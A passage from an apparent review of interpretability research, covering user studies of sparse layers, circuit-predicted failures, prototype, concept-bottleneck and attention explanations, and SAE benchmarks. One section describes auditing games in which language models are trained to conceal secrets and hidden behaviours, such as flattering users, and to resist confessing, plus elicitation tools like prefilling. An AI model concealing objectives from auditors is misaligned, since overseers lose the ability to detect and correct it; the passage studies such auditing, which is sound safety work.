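They also tested whether people could predict the model's output. Crowdworkers saw five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, each shown with its weight and a synthetic image that activates it strongly. They chose which of three photographs best matched the class, and were correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Over about 1,000 tasks per layer, with up to five workers voting on each, the workers were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The margins of error were about 3 points.

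Both layers had the same features to choose from, so the gain can't come from changes to the features. Some of it probably comes from people seeing a larger share of the sparse layer. Five features are about an eighth of the 39 that this layer used for an average class, but a tiny share of the 2,048 in the ordinary layer. That is an advantage of sparsity, but the experiment doesn't show how well people would have predicted the ordinary layer if they had seen more of it. The experiment also used an adversarially trained network, because synthetic images for ordinary networks are often hard to make out.

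The evidence about finding faults is less complete. In one study, workers looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and described what the images had in common. They identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer, but judged a smaller fraction of the patterns to be spurious, meaning part of the surroundings rather than the object. Nobody knew beforehand how many spurious patterns each layer relied on, so the study can't show whether workers missed fewer of them with the sparse layer.

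Another study used photographs that the sparse model misclassified but got right when a single feature was set to zero. Errors of this kind made up 26% of the model's total. Workers said the responsible feature matched the photograph 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. They could evidently see what had misled the model, but the study had no ordinary layer for comparison, so it doesn't measure what sparsity added.

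An automatic test compared the two layers by replacing one word in a positive sentence with a word that pushed one of the layer's features in the opposite direction. This reversed the model's judgement of the sentence 73% of the time with the sparse layer and 52% with the ordinary one.

The most persuasive example is a fault that Wong and colleagues found themselves in a version of BERT that detects toxic comments. Its developers had trained it not to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. With a sparse final layer, 43% of the words associated with the model's non-toxic features referred to such identities, which suggested that it now treated them as evidence that a comment is harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that this sparse version had classified correctly changed its classification 74% of the time. The same edit changed the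 ordinary model's classification 62% of the time, although Wong and colleagues say the problem was harder to see in the weights of its final layer. Inspecting the altered model therefore revealed a fault in the ordinary one. A single success doesn't establish how often such inspection would find a real fault or suggest one that isn't there.

### Easier to predict but no easier to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 crowdworkers, on whether people who can predict a model are better at catching its mistakes.

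Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two or eight facts about each apartment and whether participants saw its weights or just its prediction. The model's rounded predictions were the same in every condition for all but one apartment, so the conditions match more closely than two separately trained architectures could.

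The two-feature model calculated

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,516,000. That is much too high, because the model counts bathrooms without accounting for how few bedrooms there are. A participant who noticed this should have given a lower price than the model did.

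Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were by far the best at predicting its prices. In the first experiment, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than in the other conditions, judging from the test statistics. But on typical apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, even though following it would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the model less, and the published sums of squares imply that their estimates stayed about $37,000 closer to its price.

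The table shows this effect in all four experiments. To make the results comparable, it converts each test statistic t into standard deviations by

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who did and did not see the weights. A positive number means that people who saw the weights corrected the model less.

| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the weights (95% interval) |
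|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| 2: Prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.50) |
| 3: Participants first made their own estimate | 802 | 0.01 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| 4: No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.56) |
| 4: With a warning | 403 | 0.00 (−0.20 to 0.20) |

The researchers suggest that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to look at. The third experiment fits this explanation, since its participants considered each apartment before they saw the model. The warning in the fourth experiment told people that the layout was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. For another apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the effect from 0.35 to 0.16, a drop small enough to be chance. The evidence is good but not conclusive.

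Too much detail also hurt prediction. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model, behind even those who saw none. A transparent computation that is too complicated to follow may therefore be less useful than a hidden one, which is a reason to doubt that circuits with thousands of nodes are useful in practice.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also suggests that ease of prediction is a poor substitute for testing the task itself. It reports no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to identify the more accurate model. The estimated effect was 0.02, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.06.

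Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested lay participants with one simple model, and an engineer who spends days on a neural network may behave differently. The researchers' own work is an example. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see the large weight on bathrooms and worked out where the model would fail. Transparency helped the people who were looking for failures and hindered those who were trying to price apartments. (The section "Did prototype, concept and attention models stay interpretable under stricter tests?" covers user studies of prototype models.)

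### Failures predicted from a circuit

Gao and colleagues did the same with a weight-sparse transformer, predicting which inputs would fool it. The bracket-counting circuit described earlier closes two list brackets instead of one when its average signal for open brackets exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes two. In a longer list, with the same two brackets among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, and the model should mistakenly close only one. The opposite mistake should also be possible. A flat list needs one closing bracket, but an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list raises the average, and the model should mistakenly close two.

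Both predictions were correct. On long nested lists, the full model closed too few brackets, and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that represents the average. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists.

These results are strong evidence that the researchers understood how their model counts brackets, but much weaker evidence that weight sparsity makes debugging easier. Showing that it does would require a second team to spend the same time on a dense model, and a third to test the models without looking inside them. Someone could have found the same failure in either kind of model by trying longer and longer lists. The failure also doesn't prove that both models use the same mechanism, since long lists may be difficult for a dense model for some other reason.

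### Editing a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues' bridges, which are trained maps between a sparse and a dense model, offer a way to edit the dense model. At each layer, one map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training penalises inaccurate translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed models, which run the early layers of one model, then a bridge, then the later layers of the other.

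To make an edit, the researchers chose a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent something simple, such as the type of quote. They measured its activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on a prompt with the other type of quote. They then added to the dense model's activations

s × (a′ − a) × w

where w is the direction that the bridge assigns to this channel in the dense model, and s sets the strength of the edit from 0 to 1.

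This made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark. In a second test, the model had to put a colon after "while True" but a new line after "return True". Editing a channel that distinguishes these kinds of line had a smaller effect, making a colon more likely after "return True". Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe the second edit as partial.

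The experiments show that a channel someone can understand in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in the dense one, but they don't show whether the sparse model was necessary. Running the dense model on both prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other also gives a direction, with no bridge and much less compute. The bridge would be worth the extra compute if it gave more precise edits than this subtraction, or edits that worked on more prompts.

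Mack and colleagues' parity model, covered in the previous section, had a more suitable baseline, SAE features from a dense model with almost equal loss. Changing the parity model's answers took fewer edits than changing the dense model's. This comparison measures how many features a researcher has to change, but it doesn't test whether people could choose the right features from their descriptions.

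### Auditing models with planted secrets

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, and an auditor who doesn't know the fault tries to find it. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective that it was supposed to conceal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to other kinds of secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

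One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another followed an encoded instruction that it refused to reveal. A third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was male or female, but denied knowing. The auditor was a smaller language model that guessed the secret from the output of one tool.

The most effective tools, including prefilling, worked without looking inside the model. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Tools that read the model's activations, including SAEs, consistently helped the auditor but were less effective. Training on a small, narrow dataset can leave unusual traces in a model's activations, which could give these tools an unfair advantage. To avoid this, Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data for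 two of the models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

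| Tool the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Adding a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

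The best tools again worked without access to the model's internals, but without the helper model they were no better than chat alone. Tools that use internals helped with some of the easier targets. The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of target.

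Different tools help find different faults, which an average can hide. The transcripts lowered overall success, but with them the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, success fell from 60 audits to 37. An architectural change might likewise make some faults easier to find and others harder.

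Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent could fail to benefit from a tool that produced useful evidence. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. The same could happen with a more readable architecture, just as the people pricing apartments saw a weight that explained the model's mistake and still overlooked it.

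All the models in both studies are ordinary transformers with additional training, so the results compare auditing tools and don't show whether an architectural change makes a model easier to audit. The same games would also be hard to run on the altered models in this field. AuditBench's main targets have 70 billion weights and can hold a conversation, whereas Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models are small and trained on Python code. A more realistic game would plant faults in how a model completes code.

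### Does success at a task require understanding?

Some researchers think tasks like these should be the main measure of progress. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and distinguish it from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue for a similar standard. They say nobody can measure interpretability directly, so people's behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the intuitions of a model's designer.

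A task with a known answer has a clear advantage over the proxy metrics in earlier sections. An auditor either identifies the planted behaviour or doesn't, so a convincing but false explanation gets no credit. Researchers can also use such a task to compare designs that have no parts in common, without having to decide whether a circuit edge in one model is equivalent to an SAE feature in another.

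The main objection is that people can complete a task without understanding the model. An auditor who obtains a secret by prefilling the model's response has found the fault but has learned nothing about how the model represents it. This matters little if the developer only wants to find faults, but a great deal if they hope to use an understanding of the model to find faults that no prompt reveals. A game with planted faults can't show whether that would work, because researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of.

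Any claim that an architecture helps with auditing therefore needs a baseline in which the auditor has only ordinary access to the model. Suppose researchers plant the same faults in an altered and an ordinary model, and auditors have these success rates:

| Model | Chat only | Chat and internals | Gain from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Altered | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

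Auditors with access to the internals score 20 points higher on the altered model than on the unaltered one. But they score 10 points higher on it even when they can only chat, perhaps because the altered model is worse at hiding its faults. Access to the internals raises scores by 15 points on the altered model and 5 on the unaltered one, and this 10-point difference is the evidence that the altered model's internals are more useful.

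Even this comparison assumes that the planted behaviours are equally strong and equally hard to extract in both models. Small differences in training could make that assumption false. In AuditBench, when models had the weaker training against confession, the best tool succeeded in 87% of audits on those trained on documents, but its gains on those trained on conversations were comparatively modest. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often each model displayed its behaviour and how often it confessed. A comparison of architectures would need to match both rates before the audits begin.

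## Did prototype, concept and attention models stay interpretable under stricter tests?

With most altered models, auditors must first extract circuits or features. Three older families of models are meant to be more convenient, because part of their structure is supposed to explain each decision. A prototype network shows similar image patches, a concept bottleneck model lists the concepts it detected, and an attention model shows how much weight it gave each word. Researchers tested all three kinds of explanation between 2019 and 2021.

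### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

*This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with patches from training images. For a dataset of 200 bird species, it learns ten patches, called prototypes, for each species. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
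2. The model scores each region against each prototype by s = ln[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where d is the distance between their vectors and ε is a tiny positive number.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph.
4. It adds up these scores, with weights, to get a total for each species.

If ε is 0.0001, s is 9.2 for identical vectors, 2.4 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 at a distance of 1. During training, the model replaces each prototype with the nearest region vector from a training image of the same species, so people can see the image patch each prototype came from.

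The main claim for this design is that the prototypes take part in the computation, unlike examples that someone picks out afterwards. Its developers reported that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same kind of thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. They acknowledged that the design was still somewhat less accurate than the best models.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that these explanations work only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They tested both directions of this condition.

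First, they searched for faint noise, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range (about 3%), that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the photograph. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before they added the noise and the stomach afterwards, and the network still identified the right species. They then tried to move the matches of the five best-matching prototypes for each of 200 photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93.0% with another. Adversarial training reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but it also reduced the two versions' accuracy, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8% respectively.

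Most neural networks are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them, so we can conclude little about ordinary photographs from this result. In the second, more realistic test, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. People can barely see the difference. The networks' accuracy was 80 to 82% when the test images had the same compression, but only 45 to 50% when none of them did.

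The test images of the other 100 species were identical both times, so all of this loss came from the compressed species. If both halves started out equally accurate, accuracy on the compressed species fell to between 9% and 18%. The networks evidently relied on traces of compression to recognise these birds, but the explanations showed matching body parts and gave no sign that compression mattered. Training on randomly compressed images reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

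### Can people use the prototypes?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each to test whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Two of the methods they tested, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, use prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether the image contains one. BagNet, another redesigned network, adds up evidence from small regions of the image. GradCAM leaves the network unchanged and produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to its prediction.

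In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species' names to make people rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for birds, and its last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

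| Method | Correct predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between how often people believed correct predictions and how often they believed wrong ones, about 20 points, so its explanations do contain useful information. But in the four-way task, people did 17 points better with GradCAM, which adds a heatmap to an ordinary network, than with ProtoPNet, which is designed to be interpretable. That difference is larger than its margin of error of about 12 points.

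That comparison isn't perfectly matched because each method had its own interface. The four-way task also left out cases where the prototype models were wrong, which is when people most need help. GradCAM's score fell to 26.4%, no better than guessing, when its network was wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but the reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 imply that each was computed from only about ten data points. The evidence of a mismatch on ordinary photographs is therefore much weaker for ProtoPNet.

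ProtoTree's size was another obstacle. Its 511 decision nodes overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. They still did poorly, although they scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking participants to rate vague concepts too finely, hiding the model's similarity scores, and separating prototypes by class, which many of these models do not do. The objection about hidden scores is reasonable, since the model decides by adding them up. But participants who could see the scores might choose the prediction with the highest ones without judging whether the patches look alike.

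Researchers have no agreed test to settle the dispute. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier surveys of explainable AI agree that the field lacks unified evaluation metrics. People may also value explanations that give them little help. In HIVE, participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations.

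### Concept scores that say more than their names

A concept bottleneck model uses concepts that people have named, which avoids the problem of judging similarity. One network, g, predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray, and a second, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from the concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that such models had task errors comparable to those of standard networks. Users can also intervene by replacing a predicted concept with its true value, which should improve the final prediction.

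There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both are trained together, so f's errors also affect what g learns.

The weakness is that g normally outputs a score between 0 and 1, which can contain more information than a yes or no. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, so the true label for "black wings" is always 1. The model gives the first species a score of 0.95 and the second 0.85. Both scores mean "yes", so every concept prediction is correct. But f can identify every bird's species by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. Someone who reads "black wings: yes" will not know how the model told the species apart.

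This is leakage. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, leakage about the task means

I(score; label) > I(true concept; label)

In the example, the score contains one bit of information about the species, while the true concept contains none. An intervention that set the score to its true value of 1 would also reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%, because the model would assign every bird to the first species.

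*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage by giving a model just one concept. It used knee X-rays with ten medical concepts and a grade for arthritis severity. If the concept's score contains only information about that concept, the model shouldn't predict the grade better from the score than from the concept's true value. The table gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

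| Prediction from | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did, and far better than the true concept value. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the other two training methods, unlike joint training, do not encourage leakage, and that their scores predicted the grade about as well as the true values. But the sequential model's score matched or slightly beat the true value for all ten concepts, which suggests that it leaked a little too.

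Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential models can leak substantially. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and couldn't help. Half the digits were odd and half even, so accuracy without leakage should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

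The network g had learned nothing about odd and even numbers. The scores were useful because they depended on how far an image was from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Different digits lie at different distances, so even a score that always means "no" contains information about which digit the image shows.

They also tried adding an unlabeled unit to hold the extra information. They created data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. With only two of the concepts, the answer is uncertain whenever exactly one is true, which limits the AUC to 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, with ties counting half.) A jointly trained model with those two concepts reached 0.999, so their scores must have contained information about the third. The unlabeled unit didn't reliably learn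 the missing concept, and the leakage continued. In a separate experiment, removing correlations between concepts also failed to stop leakage, because uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other.

Rounding scores to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the black-wings example, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the data.

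### Removing leakage, or living with it

More recent fixes directly limit the information a representation carries. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from encoding other things. They add a penalty that pushes each part of the representation to keep only the information relevant to its concept, and report that this makes the representations more interpretable.

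According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), researchers usually judge these models by three proxy metrics: the accuracy of the final prediction, the accuracy of the concepts, and whether predictions improve when users correct concepts. The last is the most informative, because it tests how the model uses its concepts. None of them tests whether people can predict or follow the model's decisions.

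Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because real datasets rarely label every concept a task requires. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales reaches f in some other way. On bird photographs, having fewer concepts hurt models that limit leakage more than it hurt the others. He therefore allows leakage but trains the model to predict well when all its concepts have their true values, which should prevent interventions from backfiring as described above.

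This is a good argument about accuracy and correcting the model, but it is less convincing about explanation. He points out that when concepts are missing, the listed ones can't fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. But if f is simple and uses only yes-or-no concepts, a person can still work out why the model made a mistake. With leakage, the model may be right for reasons that its list of concepts doesn't show.

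### What attention weights were supposed to explain

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers combined attention with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. The recurrent network produces a vector hₜ for each word, and attention gives each word a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted average

h = Σ αₜhₜ

Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

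In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) counted attention weights as an explanation only if they were faithful, meaning that they showed why the model made its prediction. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance. They also expected different weights to change the prediction, since otherwise those weights would be an equally plausible explanation.

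Neither expectation held consistently. Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs. The average τ between attention and a measure based on gradients (how much a small change to each word would alter the prediction) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. The average τ between attention and the effect of deleting each word ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

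For one negative film review, the model gave a large attention weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasised "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information between words before attention combines their vectors. If the vectors for "was" and "waste" both contribute 3 towards a negative verdict, their weighted average is 3α + 3(1 − α) = 3, whatever the weight α. In simpler models, where each word's vector depended only on that word, attention agreed much better with the gradients (average τ of 0.48 to 0.84), which fits this explanation.

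### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two main objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. First, Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Second, attention could provide one explanation among several, so the existence of another doesn't make it false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones, which give a person a believable reason but may not match the model's process. If plausibility is enough, the existence of alternative weights doesn't count against attention, and researchers should ask people to judge the explanations.

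Their first experiment tested whether the models needed attention. In classifying news articles as business or world news, the F1 score was 0.964 with learned attention weights and 0.960 with equal weights for every word. Attention made little difference on three of the six tasks, so changing the weights on those tasks shows very little about whether attention can explain a prediction.

They then trained complete models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. On all four remaining datasets, they found models with substantially different weights and about the same F1. Jain and Wallace were therefore right that models can make similar predictions with different weights, although training a complete model couldn't change the weights as much as altering them separately for each text had.

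Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, to test whether the weights marked useful words. The table lists the network's F1 score with each set of weights.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
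| From the ordinary attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights were clearly not arbitrary. The full film reviews give the clearest comparison. The imitating model was as accurate as the ordinary one there (0.905 and 0.902), but the simple network did worse with the imitating model's weights than with equal weights. The diabetes result is less clear because the imitating model was less accurate than the ordinary one (0.690 compared with 0.775).

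But this experiment tests whether attention finds informative words, not whether the original model relied on them. The imitating models don't settle that either, because they show only that a model can have misleading weights, not that ordinary training produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights in trained classifiers. They found that larger weights tended to matter more but didn't reliably predict the effects of the changes, and gradient-based rankings often predicted them better.

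Researchers still use attention in both ways. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents the weights on sentences in a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks them by removing the highest-weighted sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This is a better test than looking at the weights alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies language models told not to use a particular word. Attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it, so the weights didn't distinguish failure from success. The paper treats attention as showing where information can flow, not what the model does with it.

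### Where the explanations failed

In all three families, the visible structure was part of the computation. ProtoPNet compared image patches, but its similarity measure could respond to compression that people hardly notice. Concept models made predictions from named scores, but those scores could also contain information about the label. Attention models weighted one vector per word, but each vector could contain information from other words.

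People had read meaning into these models by assuming that what the model treated as similar also looked similar to a person, that a concept's score contained only that concept, and that a word's vector represented only that word. SoLU's hidden features and the unfaithful circuits in earlier sections involved the same kind of mistake. The most revealing experiments tested these assumptions directly, by changing something a person would ignore or by comparing a concept's score with its true value.

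## Is interpretability one quantity that can be optimized?

ProtoPNet shows the comparisons behind each decision, but people who saw them still believed about half of its wrong predictions. One could call the model interpretable because its structure is visible, or uninterpretable because seeing that structure helped people so little. Anyone who wants to rank architectures by interpretability, or train a network to be more interpretable, needs to know whether these judgements are about one quantity or several.

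### Several properties under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which can be informative without showing how it works. He then divided transparency into three properties:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the model's entire calculation in a reasonable time.
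- Decomposability: each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution.

These properties can conflict. Researchers understand the training of linear models much better than that of deep networks. But a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's performance, and people may not be able to tell what those inputs mean. Simulatability can also mean either that a person can take in the whole model or that they can follow a single prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels can have over a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in, but following one decision takes 20 steps.

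Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) criticizes how often people still treat interpretability as a single property.

Others have tried to rank or combine these properties. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't work under Lipton's definitions. A decision tree with three splits on anonymised inputs is easy to simulate, but it isn't decomposable because the reader can't tell what the inputs mean.

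*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) learned a single score from people's answers about what a formula outputs and how it behaves when one variable changes. Description length is another candidate for a common factor. If shorter accurate descriptions are easier to understand, then small circuits, few active features and predictable units should tend to occur together.

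If interpretability is one quantity, different measures of it should rise and fall together across models and predict how well people do. If it is several properties, a change that improves one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse. For example, pruning made a vision transformer's weights more modular without making its circuits smaller. But measures can also agree because they all respond to something else, such as the model being worse, or disagree because they are noisy.

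### Better scores from a less sparse model

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper et al., 2025) found that several measures of interpretability improved together while sparsity, a common proxy for it, seemed to fall. The researchers added gates to a small language model trained on TinyStories. For each input, the gates select k units and switch off the rest. Training minimises the sum of two losses, one with the gates and one without. The researchers then removed the gates, leaving an ordinary transformer.

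They trained eight versions, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 8. In half of them, each layer selected its own units, and in the other half, the units were selected after a first pass through the whole network.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Self-ablating models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in the circuit for one task | 79 | 30 to 70 | Better |
| Average number of active SAE features | 7.22 | 4.01 to 5.48 | Better |
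| Share of performance kept with SAE reconstructions | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.72 | Better |
| Average explanation score | 0.41 | 0.46 (one version tested) | Better |
| L1 norm | 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.76 | Less sparse |
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.47 to 6.97 | Worse |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that specialised units matter more than overall sparsity. But their evidence that the models became less sparse is weak, because it relies on a rise in the L1 norm. This norm is the sum of absolute values, so it can rise because values get larger, even if the number of nonzero values stays the same. They also describe it as a norm of activations in one place and a norm of weights in another.

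The improvements could also all be because the self-ablating models learned less, which may have left less to explain. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so their losses were about 7 to 11% higher. The circuit search also used a fixed threshold for keeping parts, so the circuits may not have performed equally well.

The two main measures, circuit edges and active SAE features, agree only loosely across the eight versions. Their rank correlation is about 0.44, which could easily be chance with so few models. One version had 54 edges and 4.9 active features, while another had 38 edges and 5.48 active features, so which of the two is more interpretable depends on the measure.

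### Agreement among SAE benchmarks

SAEs are more convenient for this question because researchers can train many on the same model and score each in several ways. *SAEBench* (2025) is a standard collection of such tests. It found that Matryoshka SAEs, which organise features into nested levels, separate features much better than other designs despite slightly worse reconstruction. Sparsity and reconstruction scores alone would not have revealed this advantage.

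In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined whether these tests agree. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across four deliberately different SAEs and 0.08 across four similar Matryoshka SAEs. The metrics may share a coarse factor that distinguishes good SAEs from bad ones but not good ones from slightly better ones. The low figure isn't strong evidence against a common factor, since correlations shrink when the SAEs being compared differ so little that most of the variation in their scores is noise. On several metrics, a different Matryoshka design scored best in each of three training runs.

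Some metrics failed more seriously, by favoring SAEs that matched the true features less closely. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features and built a perfect SAE for comparison, using the true directions and activations of the features it covered. One test, spurious correlation removal, trains a biased classifier, such as one whose training examples of doctors are all men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the features linked to the irrelevant attribute. Even at its standard setting, this test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features ablated, the test's scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely the SAEs matched the true features.

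Sparse probing, which uses only a few features at a time, did much better. Its correlations with the same measure ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 on tasks that combined features the SAEs should and should not have learned.

A good score doesn't establish that an SAE is useful in practice. Chanin cites experiments in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, and steering a model with SAE features worked less well than prompting it. He takes these results to suggest that the usual proxies overstate how well SAEs perform on practical tasks.

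### Testing proxies against a trade-off

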